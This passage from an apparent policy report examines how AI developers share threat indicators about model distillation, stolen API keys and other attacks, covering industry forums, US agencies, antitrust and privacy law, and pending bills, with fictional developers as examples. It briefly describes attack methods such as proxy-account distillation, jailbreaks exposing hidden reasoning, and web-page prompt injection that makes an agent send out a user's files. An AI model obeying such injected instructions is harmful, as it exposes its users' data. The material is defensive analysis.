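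xAI, which makes Grok, was not among the participants in May, and there has apparently been no report of it joining since. The agencies' September advisory lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled and Grok Code Fast-1 among those that Moonshot used. xAI therefore probably has records that would help the Forum's members, and could use theirs.

Elon Musk signed a White House accord on AI safety for xAI on 29 September, alongside executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Those meetings might bring xAI closer to the others, but the accord covers internal controls and audits, not the exchange of indicators.

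The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with "other frontier AI companies". That description fits xAI, but arguably also Alibaba and Moonshot, so the Forum will need a criterion besides model quality. The Forum also wants to explore sharing with governments and to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Direct exchange

Developers can also share indicators outside the Forum. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, according to HEAL Security. A cloud provider is often the most useful recipient because it holds the registration and payment details of customers who reach Claude through its platform. It also already has a contract with Anthropic, which the two companies can use to set terms for how each may use the other's data.

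An analyst who knows whom to phone can pass on a private warning very quickly. But if ten companies each wanted a written agreement with every other, they would need 45 agreements, whereas with a central body each company would sign only one. Private exchange also works better for companies whose staff already know each other, so a new developer without those contacts may be left out.

### One finding, from detection to feedback

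Larkfield, the fictional developer that found 412 accounts sending its model the same prompt, would have had to check the accounts it had flagged before uploading anything. Suppose its monitoring originally flagged 440, and an analyst found that 28 belonged to students on a programming course who had copied the prompt from a worksheet. She would take those 28 off the list, because otherwise the description she sent might lead every recipient to investigate students.

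She then removes personal data.

| What Larkfield has | What it sends |
|---|---|
| Names and email addresses on the accounts | Nothing, because some may belong to victims of identity theft |
| Full requests, some containing other people's code | Only the template that the operator added to each request |
| 37 payment cards | The number of cards, with an offer to compare them if another company finds a match |
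| The address of a server | The address and the dates when it was active |
| A log of every request | A short description: new accounts that each send about 900 requests a day, around the clock |

A lawyer checks that the sharing agreement covers the report and that the report reveals nothing about Larkfield's prices, sales or plans. He deletes a line about how much the accounts had spent. The review might take an hour if the companies have agreed on standard fields in advance. Otherwise it might take a week, and by then the operator may have changed servers.

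Next, the analyst chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label. TLP:RED would restrict the report to the individuals who receive it, so they couldn't share it with the rest of their security team. TLP:GREEN would let them share it with their wider professional community, which is too many people while the campaign is running. She marks the server's address TLP:AMBER, which lets a recipient pass it to a client, such as a business that offers the recipient's model in its own app.

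TLP:AMBER lets recipients share information with their clients, who for a security company are usually the people it protects. That would be risky for the prompt template, because a model developer's clients may include the proxy. The analyst therefore marks the template TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which restricts it to the recipient's own organisation.

TLP labels only govern who may see a report, so companies still need an agreement on how recipients may use it. The labels also have no legal force of their own. TLP doesn't appear in the Forum's public descriptions of its agreement, so members may use some other system.

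Brackwater, the second fictional developer, collects the address from the TAXII server as before, and one of its analysts receives the template directly. Brackwater finds 90 accounts that used the address, and its staff first examine the 40 that also sent some version of the template. The other 50 may be unrelated customers of the same proxy.

Brackwater replies that it first saw the address six days before Larkfield did. It includes a reworded version of the template and warns that three of the 40 accounts belong to a company that tests models for safety. Larkfield searches for the new wording, finds 25 more accounts, and corrects its description so that other recipients don't suspect the testing company. Brackwater gains little from sending this reply, so an exchange may need to require feedback to get any.

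### The US government's channels

Companies can also report to the government or receive warnings from it. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a partnership that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, runs with companies and foreign agencies. According to CISA, the JCDC's January 2025 AI playbook guides partners through voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains the legal protections and what CISA will do with a report. It's unclear how often AI developers have used the playbook.

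The questions agencies ask can also be a poor fit for attacks on models. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory about ordinary hacking, asks victims for the location of the incident, the number of people affected and the type of equipment involved. These questions make sense for a hacked hospital but mean little when thousands of accounts are querying a model through three cloud platforms.

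In the other direction, the White House promised in an April 2026 memo to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including "the tactics employed and actors involved". Michael Kratsios's memo, known as NSTM-4, also commits the government to helping companies coordinate with each other and develop best practices. The Next Web notes that the memo is a policy statement and is not binding.

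Government intelligence agencies may know who owns a proxy when its customers and suppliers don't. But they often can't reveal how they know, and a warning without the evidence behind it is harder for a developer to check or act on.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, finds the plan underwhelming. He compares it to the US government measures that failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft, and thinks tighter controls on chip exports would do more. He concedes that the promised actions are reasonable and will make some difference. His objection is a good reason not to expect information sharing to end distillation, but sharing could still help developers find campaigns sooner.

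In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went further, giving the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including from distillation. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises and help with vetting staff, which could be useful against insiders. The deadline passed by late October, and it is unclear whether the agencies met it.

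The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows exceptions of up to a year, for reasons such as threat intelligence sharing. A developer in a dispute with the administration could therefore lose most of its government work but still exchange warnings with the agencies, at least for a while.

Congress may add another channel. In April a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a voluntary and confidential way for model owners to share information with the government. Just Security expects the information to flow both ways in practice. After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

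Public advisories reach the most people. A small developer with no government contacts could read the September advisory on distillation, marked TLP:CLEAR, on the day it came out, but so could DeepSeek and Moonshot. Agencies therefore have good reason to describe general methods in public advisories and send live addresses and prompt templates privately.

In July 2026, CISA also set up a framework of advisory councils called ANCHOR-CI. It replaces one from 2006 that, according to Cybersecurity Dive, had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four kinds of council: for sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for regions, and for industries outside the traditional sectors. AI developers would fit best in the last kind, but Edwards doesn't mention a council for them. The councils exist to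 advise the government and coordinate plans, so they are probably too slow for exchanging addresses that expire in days. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years unless the homeland security secretary extends it.

The US government doesn't treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector of its own. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urges it to do so and to make CISA the lead agency. However, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) finds CISA absent from public discussions of the new task force and cites experts who say the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. JCDC and ANCHOR-CI both depend on CISA, so they could lose influence if the task force takes over CISA's role.

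On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Model developers would learn little from these reports about stolen keys or distillation, unless the attackers had also gained access to a model illegally.

### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector such as banking or water.

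More than a year later, there is still no sign that the centre has launched. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said the government didn't want to duplicate what companies already had.

A private body reportedly took the name AI-ISAC in October 2025. It is separate from the centre that the government's Action Plan called for, and the shared name could easily confuse companies looking for an official place to send a report.

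The information technology industry already has an ISAC, IT-ISAC, which doubts that anyone needs a new one for AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use. There is no special ISAC for phishing or malware, and an analyst needs to see all the threats to a sector together to decide which are most urgent. The government also has trusted ways to send sensitive intelligence to existing ISACs and can use them today.

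IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument is convincing for attacks that use AI, because a bank facing an AI-written phishing email needs advice from people who know banks. The argument is weaker for attacks on the models themselves. The victims of those attacks are a handful of developers, so a list of transfer stations is of little use to a water company. Most of the evidence is in the logs of the developers and of cloud companies.

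These developers may not need a new ISAC, because the Forum already connects six of them. A government centre would be most useful if it connected the Forum to the cloud companies, aggregators and smaller developers that aren't members. If it only connected the same six companies, they would have to send every warning twice.

### Allies and Europe

The American agencies often publish advice jointly with allies. In April 2024 the NSA released guidance on deploying AI systems securely with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several other countries warned that Chinese hackers were increasingly hiding behind networks of hijacked home routers. Uren reports that one network may serve several hacking groups. The warning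 wasn't specifically about AI, but it matters to any developer trying to trace an intruder, because the address in its logs may belong to an innocent household whose router many attackers have used.

According to Just Security, the State Department told American diplomats on 24 April to raise distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with their host governments. This could help if a host government acts against a proxy operator on its territory, but diplomatic channels are a slow way to share network addresses.

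The EU relies more on law. Its NIS2 directive on network security provides for companies to share threat information voluntarily, and requires cloud providers and many others to report significant incidents. These rules cover networks in general and were not written to address the copying of a model through its answers.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Companies and lawmakers often use "information sharing" to mean any of three activities. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, and from incident response, in which it deals with the damage. A theft of model weights might call for all three.

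| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition, usually by a deadline | As soon as the company finds the incident |
| Who | Developers, researchers and governments, in every direction | The company to an authority | The company, its contractors and sometimes government agencies |
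| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and recovery |
| After a theft of weights | Warn other developers about the phishing domain | Tell the regulator what the thief took and when | Close the stolen accounts and block the server that received the files |

Reporting is often a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the companies that signed it five days to make a first report of a serious security breach, including a theft of model weights.

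The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from such duties. If a warning to other companies could trigger an obligation to report, lawyers would advise their companies to send fewer warnings. Companies would probably stop sharing near misses and odd signals first, because they don't have to share them and doing so can be embarrassing. The Forum also warns that early deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies must explain what went wrong before they know, and that agencies need enough staff to act on the reports they receive.

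Strict reporting rules would burden the Forum's members, so they have a self-interested reason to prefer voluntary sharing. Voluntary sharing also depends on each company's judgement about who needs to know. After the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, executives decided not to inform the FBI. A reporting rule covering such incidents would have taken that decision away from them.

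One way to keep reporting to the regulator separate from sharing with the Forum, without weakening either, is to have the incident itself trigger the duty to report. A developer whose weights were stolen would have to tell the regulator whether or not it had told the Forum, and warning the Forum about a suspicious domain would not create a duty to report. Companies would then have no reason to withhold warnings from each other to avoid the regulator.

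### The case for opening the exchange

Outsiders have found several of the attacks and weaknesses that developers now defend against. Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malicious LiteLLM package, and academics showed how often resellers' models fail an identity test. Both did this without the developers' private data. With some of that data, outsiders could also test whether detection methods work on real campaigns and check public accusations that now rest mostly on the accusers' word.

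Backdoor triggers and the version numbers of malicious software releases are as relevant to smaller developers as to large ones, but smaller developers are less likely to have staff who could find several hundred coordinated accounts unaided. If the largest developers get better at shutting out resellers, some of the resellers' traffic may move to companies that were never warned about them.

The main argument against admitting more members is that warnings would be more likely to leak. If each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking a given warning, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10 percent with five recipients and 64 percent with 50. An attacker could also set up a small AI company to join. The Forum warns that an exchange with a vague mandate can overwhelm its members with irrelevant reports.

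How much a leak matters depends on what leaks. The operator of a proxy soon notices that a provider has blocked its server, so a leaked address does defenders little harm, but a leaked detection rule could let every copyist evade it. Developers could keep such rules in a small group, send everyone the numbers of malicious versions, and send triggers privately to any vetted organisation that trains models. After a campaign ends, researchers could receive old prompt templates and anonymised traffic under a contract that forbids them to identify users. The Forum could also publish the number of warnings its members exchange each month and the typical delay, neither of which would help an attacker much.

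## What the law permits companies to share

Developers can be sued for exchanging warnings, even if they do it carefully. A customer might sue a developer for passing their details to a rival, and a reseller that lost access everywhere at once might accuse the developers of conspiring against it. The main US protection against such suits is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress wrote it for attacks on ordinary networks, and specialists disagree about how far it covers attacks on AI models.

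### The 2015 Act

The Act lets companies share cyber threat indicators with each other and with the government. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits these to information that is "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a way of getting past a security control, a security vulnerability, an attacker's probing of a system, the harm an incident caused, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. Companies may also share defensive measures, such as a firewall rule or a program that recognises malicious traffic.

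The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies share indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the Act overrides US privacy laws that would otherwise forbid it. The Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act. Nobody has a duty to share a warning or act on one.

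Recipients must follow any lawful restriction the sender places on an indicator, so the Act may make a Traffic Light Protocol label legally binding.

A company that shares an indicator with the government gets the Act's full protection only if it uses the right channel. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains that a company is generally protected from lawsuits if it reports through Homeland Security's automated system, web form or email address. If it sends the indicator directly to another agency, such as the NSA, it usually loses that protection, even if the agency immediately forwards the report to Homeland Security. The Act's other protections still apply. For example, agencies can't release the indicator under freedom of information laws or use it to regulate the company's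 lawful activities.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It only has to remove what it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, and it can use software to do this instead of a human reviewer. In the guidance's example of a phishing email, the company may share the sender's address but should usually remove the recipients' names. It may name a victim's account if others can't recognise the attack without it, for instance when someone sends phishing emails from one employee's stolen account at a large company.

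### A law that keeps expiring

The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November in the law that ended a government shutdown, and has since extended it through short-term funding bills, with further gaps. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) refers to "a handful". A stopgap bill in September 2026 moved the end date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). On 8 December, House leaders introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again.

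Most of the opposition comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over speech on social media, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to put an extension to 2035 in the annual defence bill instead (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects it to go to Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

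A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but companies lose the Act's protections for anything they share before Congress restores it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. That could matter more for AI developers than for the Alliance's members, who had been exchanging indicators for years before the Act first lapsed.

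### Does it cover attacks on models?

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the confidentiality, integrity, availability or security of the system or its data. This definition plainly covers stealing model weights, slipping malware into a package such as LiteLLM, and hiding instructions in a web page to make an agent send out a user's files.

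Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The Act covers methods of defeating a "security control", which it defines as a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A prompt that makes Claude reveal its hidden reasoning defeats a control on confidential information, but one that makes it explain how to build a bomb defeats a safeguard that protects the public, and may leave the developer's system as secure as before. The Forum's members share both kinds of prompt, but the Act may protect them only when they share the first.

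Distillation raises a further problem because the Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that "solely" breaches consumer terms of service or a consumer licence, and much of the evidence against distillers is that they broke terms of use. The effect of this exclusion depends on how the distillers got access.

A thief who uses a retailer's stolen API key does much more than break a contract, because the thief runs up the retailer's bill without its consent and may exhaust its usage allowance. The developer can share the address of the thief's server, the script that tested the key and the pattern of one-word messages, but it should normally leave out the retailer's name.

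The status of a falsely registered business account is less clear. Its owner agreed to commercial terms, so on a plain reading the consumer exclusion doesn't apply. But the account must still meet the main definition, and the developer did authorise it, although the owner obtained that authorisation by deception. The developer has a good argument that the account meets the definition if the owner registered with a stolen identity, came back after a ban or extracted hidden reasoning. The argument is weaker if the owner only asked ordinary coding questions and saved the answers, because the developer sells those answers to anyone who pays. The guidance adds that heavy but authorised use of a system isn't a threat, even if it incidentally causes harm.

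The exclusion most clearly covers overuse of a consumer subscription. If four friends split a $200 plan and use it day and night, they have broken a consumer agreement and probably nothing else, so the Act does not protect a developer that warns competitors about them. But the exclusion applies only to conduct that "solely" involves such a breach. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, conduct that breaches a consumer agreement can still be a threat if it separately meets the definition. StepFun's alleged pool of employee subscriptions might therefore qualify if the company used it to access protected reasoning, but heavy use alone would not be enough.

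A developer can avoid part of this problem by describing the flaw instead of the customer. The consumer exclusion applies to threats, but the Act separately allows companies to share security vulnerabilities, meaning any attribute of software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Anthropic could have used this provision to warn others that thinking signatures revealed hidden reasoning, whoever was exploiting them. The antitrust exemption, however, covers only exchanges that help address a cybersecurity threat, so the developer would still need to link the flaw to one.

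Supporters of new legislation tend to understate what the Act already covers. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office of a bill he co-sponsors, states that "no equivalent protection exists for AI threat-sharing". That is too sweeping, since the theft of weights, keys and passwords is a familiar kind of cyberattack. Daniel's view is more convincing. He thinks he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he would still like Congress to add distillation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also sees some merit in using the 2015 Act but thinks it would be prudent to add AI explicitly.

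### The antitrust worry

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, regardless of justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private suit normally pays three times the damage it caused.

Companies face little antitrust risk if they exchange only technical warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The risk grows when companies decide together what to do about a customer. Suppose two fictional developers, Larkfield and Brackwater, considered the following steps and no antitrust exemption applied.

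| Step | How a court might see it |
|---|---|
| Larkfield sends the address of a server that phished its staff | Ordinary security |
| Larkfield sends a prompt template, and Brackwater searches its own logs and decides for itself which accounts to close | Ordinary security |
| They exchange full customer lists and spending figures to look for matches | An exchange of commercial secrets, even if they had a good reason |
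| They agree to close every account that either one flags | Possibly a joint refusal to deal, also called a boycott |
| They agree to end bulk discounts because distillers use them | Price-fixing |
| They agree to hold back new models for 90 days so that distillers can't copy them | A restriction of output |

Transfer stations undercut the developers' own prices, so the boycott problem is a practical one. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that General Motors and some of its dealers had illegally conspired to stop other dealers from selling cars through discounters. Developers would reply that transfer stations, unlike the car discounters, rely on false accounts and stolen cards. That answer is strong for most transfer stations, but an aggregator that buys its access honestly and resells it cheaply could have a real case. Developers are much harder to accuse of an agreement if each one decides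 on its own evidence.

The 2015 Act doesn't remove this risk. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act permits boycotts, price-fixing, or the exchange of prices, customer lists, or plans for future competition. A long list of flagged accounts could resemble a customer list.

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress in June that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony and says that a researcher who finds a problem that also affects a competitor must first ask a lawyer. The lawyer can't give a quick answer, so a busy researcher may not bother to ask. The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in December 2024, when they withdrew their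 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask either agency to review a plan in advance, but an answer often takes months.

Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were helping one another detect distillation through the Forum, though within limits. Just Security therefore goes too far in writing that US companies are not working together against it. Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse to keep useful information from rivals. Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries play a part.

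### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored the House version, H.R. 9914. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about any of six "covered artificial intelligence security risks".

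According to the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, these are the potential for AI to:

- be stolen, distilled or weaponised by a "covered nation", or an entity it owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
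- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure
- escape oversight, for instance by making it much harder for its developer to monitor it or switch it off
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Unauthorised access explicitly includes copying weights, planting backdoors, and "systematic querying" designed to distil a model. The bill has no exclusion for consumer terms, so a developer wouldn't have to argue about whether an account was a business or consumer account.

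The first item may not fit the known distillers very well. The NSA, CISA and FBI write only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which doesn't show that it owns, controls or directs Moonshot or DeepSeek. Developers could rely on the last item instead, because it also covers access "for the benefit of" a covered nation. They also wouldn't have to prove who was behind a particular campaign, since the bill defines a risk as a potential for harm. But the bill might not cover a campaign by a European start-up, or the Storm-2139 group, which used stolen keys to make sexual images of celebrities, though the 2015 Act would cover the stolen keys.

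The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes if they make up only an insubstantial part of the action. This could lead to long arguments, because a developer that stops distillation also protects its own sales. A judge might regard that as a side effect of security or as a substantial second purpose.

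The bill would require companies that receive information to use it for security and to have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. For example, a security team could not pass a warning to colleagues who set prices. The Forum's agreement already limits members to a list of permitted uses, so members may need few new rules. The bill also rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the 2015 Act, it doesn't mention customer lists or competitive plans, so companies might find it easier to compare flagged accounts.

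| | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Threats to information systems, and flaws in them | Six AI security risks |
| Distillation | Not mentioned | Named |
| Antitrust | Exempts sharing against cybersecurity threats | Exempts sharing if the company proves its purpose and good faith |
| Other lawsuits, such as over privacy | Courts must dismiss them | No protection |
| Personal data | Companies must remove what they know to be irrelevant | No rule |
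| Agreements to delay a model | No protection | Protects them after notice to the Justice Department |
| End date | 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it | None |

A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice specifying the risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need its approval, and the public wouldn't see the notice. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the risks overall. The text requires notice only for these delays and limits, so companies could exchange warnings without giving notice, although Schiff's summary describes the requirement as covering "any coordinated action".

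### Support, objections and prospects

The bill has a wide range of supporters, including Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). They mostly argue that companies need clear rules to react quickly. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI adds that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Just Security argues that new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help but wouldn't be enough, because it can't stop private lawsuits or state-law claims. Its writers helped with the bill through their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, which drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors.

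The argument about private lawsuits is a good one, but the bill may reassure lawyers less than its supporters expect. It puts the burden of proof on the company, so a company that followed the rules could still spend years in court proving that it did. The 2015 Act, by contrast, requires judges to dismiss suits promptly.

Delays are more contentious than warnings. Just Security defends the clause partly as a measure against distillation. If one developer limits a powerful model to trusted partners but another releases a comparable one, Chinese laboratories can copy the second model, so the limits work only if both companies adopt them. Felstead calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most useful safety measure, but says it could easily look like an illegal restriction of output. Customers would have to wait for better models, and established companies could use a pause to protect their lead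 or their prices.

In October the Trump administration rejected AI companies' request for a broad exemption that would have let them coordinate a slowdown, calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That criticism fits the bill's delay clause better than its rules on sharing. The White House promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it might accept a bill that covered only warnings.

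Others question whether companies need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November debate about coordinated slowdowns, offered contributors the position that existing law can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. That is probably true for technical indicators, and the 2014 statement supports it, but it is much less certain for agreements to cut off customers or hold back models.

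Neither version of the bill appears to have reached a vote, and both will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it's unclear whether the final law will include it.

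Two other bills deal with distillation. H.R. 8283, which a House committee advanced in April, would create the confidential channel to the government described earlier. A bipartisan bill from October would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The guidance wouldn't exempt anyone from antitrust law, but a widely accepted definition of a distillation attack could help a company argue that it shared information for security.

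### Prompts are people's communications

Even with an antitrust exemption, a developer might not be allowed to show a competitor what a customer wrote. The main US law on this is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that transmit or store communications for the public from knowingly disclosing their contents, with some exceptions.

It's unclear how this law applies to a chatbot. A developer that stores and processes prompts resembles the "remote computing services" that the law covers. But that part of the law protects only contents that the provider may not use for purposes other than storing and processing them, so a developer whose terms let it train on prompts could argue that the protection doesn't apply. It could also argue that it is the intended recipient of the prompts and can therefore consent to disclosing them, but relying on either argument would be risky.

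One exception allows a provider to disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. Larkfield is arguably protecting itself if it sends Brackwater a distiller's prompt to find out whether the same operator is using both companies, but the exception fits less well if it sends the prompt only as a favour. Larkfield can also rely on the account holder's consent, perhaps obtained through its terms of service. With a reseller proxy, the account holder is the proxy's operator, and the programmer whose code is in the prompt may never have agreed to anything with Larkfield.

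The law is less strict about records that don't reveal what a customer wrote, such as names, payment details and login times. A provider can share these more freely with another company than with the government. It can voluntarily give them to the government only under an exception, such as consent or an emergency. The promises in the developer's privacy policy still apply, and other privacy laws may too.

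The 2015 Act overrides these restrictions for anything that counts as a cyber threat indicator, so its definitions matter for privacy as well as antitrust. The July bill has no such override, so even if it passed, a developer that warned others about distillation could still face a privacy suit unless the 2015 Act also covered the warning. The 2015 Act wouldn't protect a developer that sent its full request logs. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice warn that bulk logs probably contain much that isn't an indicator, and they advise companies to take particular care with what users write.

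The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to developers that offer their models to people in the EU, and American law can't override it. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which often includes network addresses. A company can share such data if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights don't outweigh. The regulation's preamble recognises network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests, but for security it allows only what is "strictly necessary and proportionate". A developer could probably justify sharing the address of a server that controls 400 false accounts, but would struggle to justify sharing the conversations of everyone who used that server.

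Conversations are particularly risky to share because people tell chatbots about their health, religion and politics. The GDPR generally forbids companies to process such details without explicit consent or another specific ground, and a legitimate interest doesn't qualify. It also restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, which could make it harder to share a list of suspected card thieves. The developer also needs an approved legal basis for transferring the data to a recipient in the United States.

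Hashing helps only if the recipient can't reverse it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may not count as personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it. Plain hashes of card numbers are easy to reverse, so a list of them would probably still be personal data. A prompt template that the operator wrote and attached to every request usually contains no information about any individual, so a developer can share it with little risk under American or European privacy law.

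## Acting on shared indicators, and whether it works

Brackwater, the fictional developer that received Larkfield's warning, found 40 accounts that had used the suspicious server and sent a version of the same prompt. It now has to decide how to respond. Most responses burden honest customers, and many also alert the operator.

| Response | Cost to honest users | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
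| Search past logs | Some privacy, if staff read their requests | Nothing |
| Watch the accounts | The same | Nothing, and the copying continues |
| Ask for identification | Delay, and exclusion of people without accepted documents | Which accounts look suspicious |
| Limit requests | Heavy users have to wait or go elsewhere | Roughly where the limit is |
| Close the accounts | A business may lose a product that depends on the model | Within minutes, that the provider has found them |
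| Change the answers | Worse service, perhaps without knowing it | Nothing, until the operator compares answers across accounts |
| Sue | Little, unless a court demands their records | Whatever evidence the public filings contain |

Brackwater loses little by searching its logs first. If it leaves the accounts open to watch them, it may learn how the operation works. But if each account sends 900 requests a day, as Larkfield's did, the operator will collect about half a million more answers in two weeks. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the work from data collection to launch. Anthropic doesn't say whether it left accounts open to do this.

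Closing accounts may stop the copying only briefly, since the operator's software can switch to another route automatically. If Brackwater closes each account as it finds it, the operator can also compare the closed accounts with those still open and work out which card or prompt led to their detection. Closing them all on the same day hides this information, which is one reason video game companies often ban cheaters in waves. Brackwater should first take the safety-testing company's three accounts off its list.

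Identity checks and usage limits work best against people with few accounts. A large operator can recruit people to pass the checks and can open more accounts to stay under the limits.

Lawsuits work better when the defendant has something a court can seize. Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 took away a website the group depended on, but a company with no property or customers in the United States can probably ignore an American judgment. Governments have other means, such as sanctions, and The Next Web notes that advisories like the one in September tend to appear shortly before talk of them.

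### Worse answers for suspected copyists

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI ask American developers to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that copiers gain less. SecureWorld lists three kinds of change: shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and a different style. If a suspect asks for 15 percent of 240, the model could answer "36" without any working, add a tenth of 240 to a twentieth of it instead of multiplying by 0.15 as usual, or give the usual steps in unusual wording. All three answers are right, but a model trained on them might learn less.

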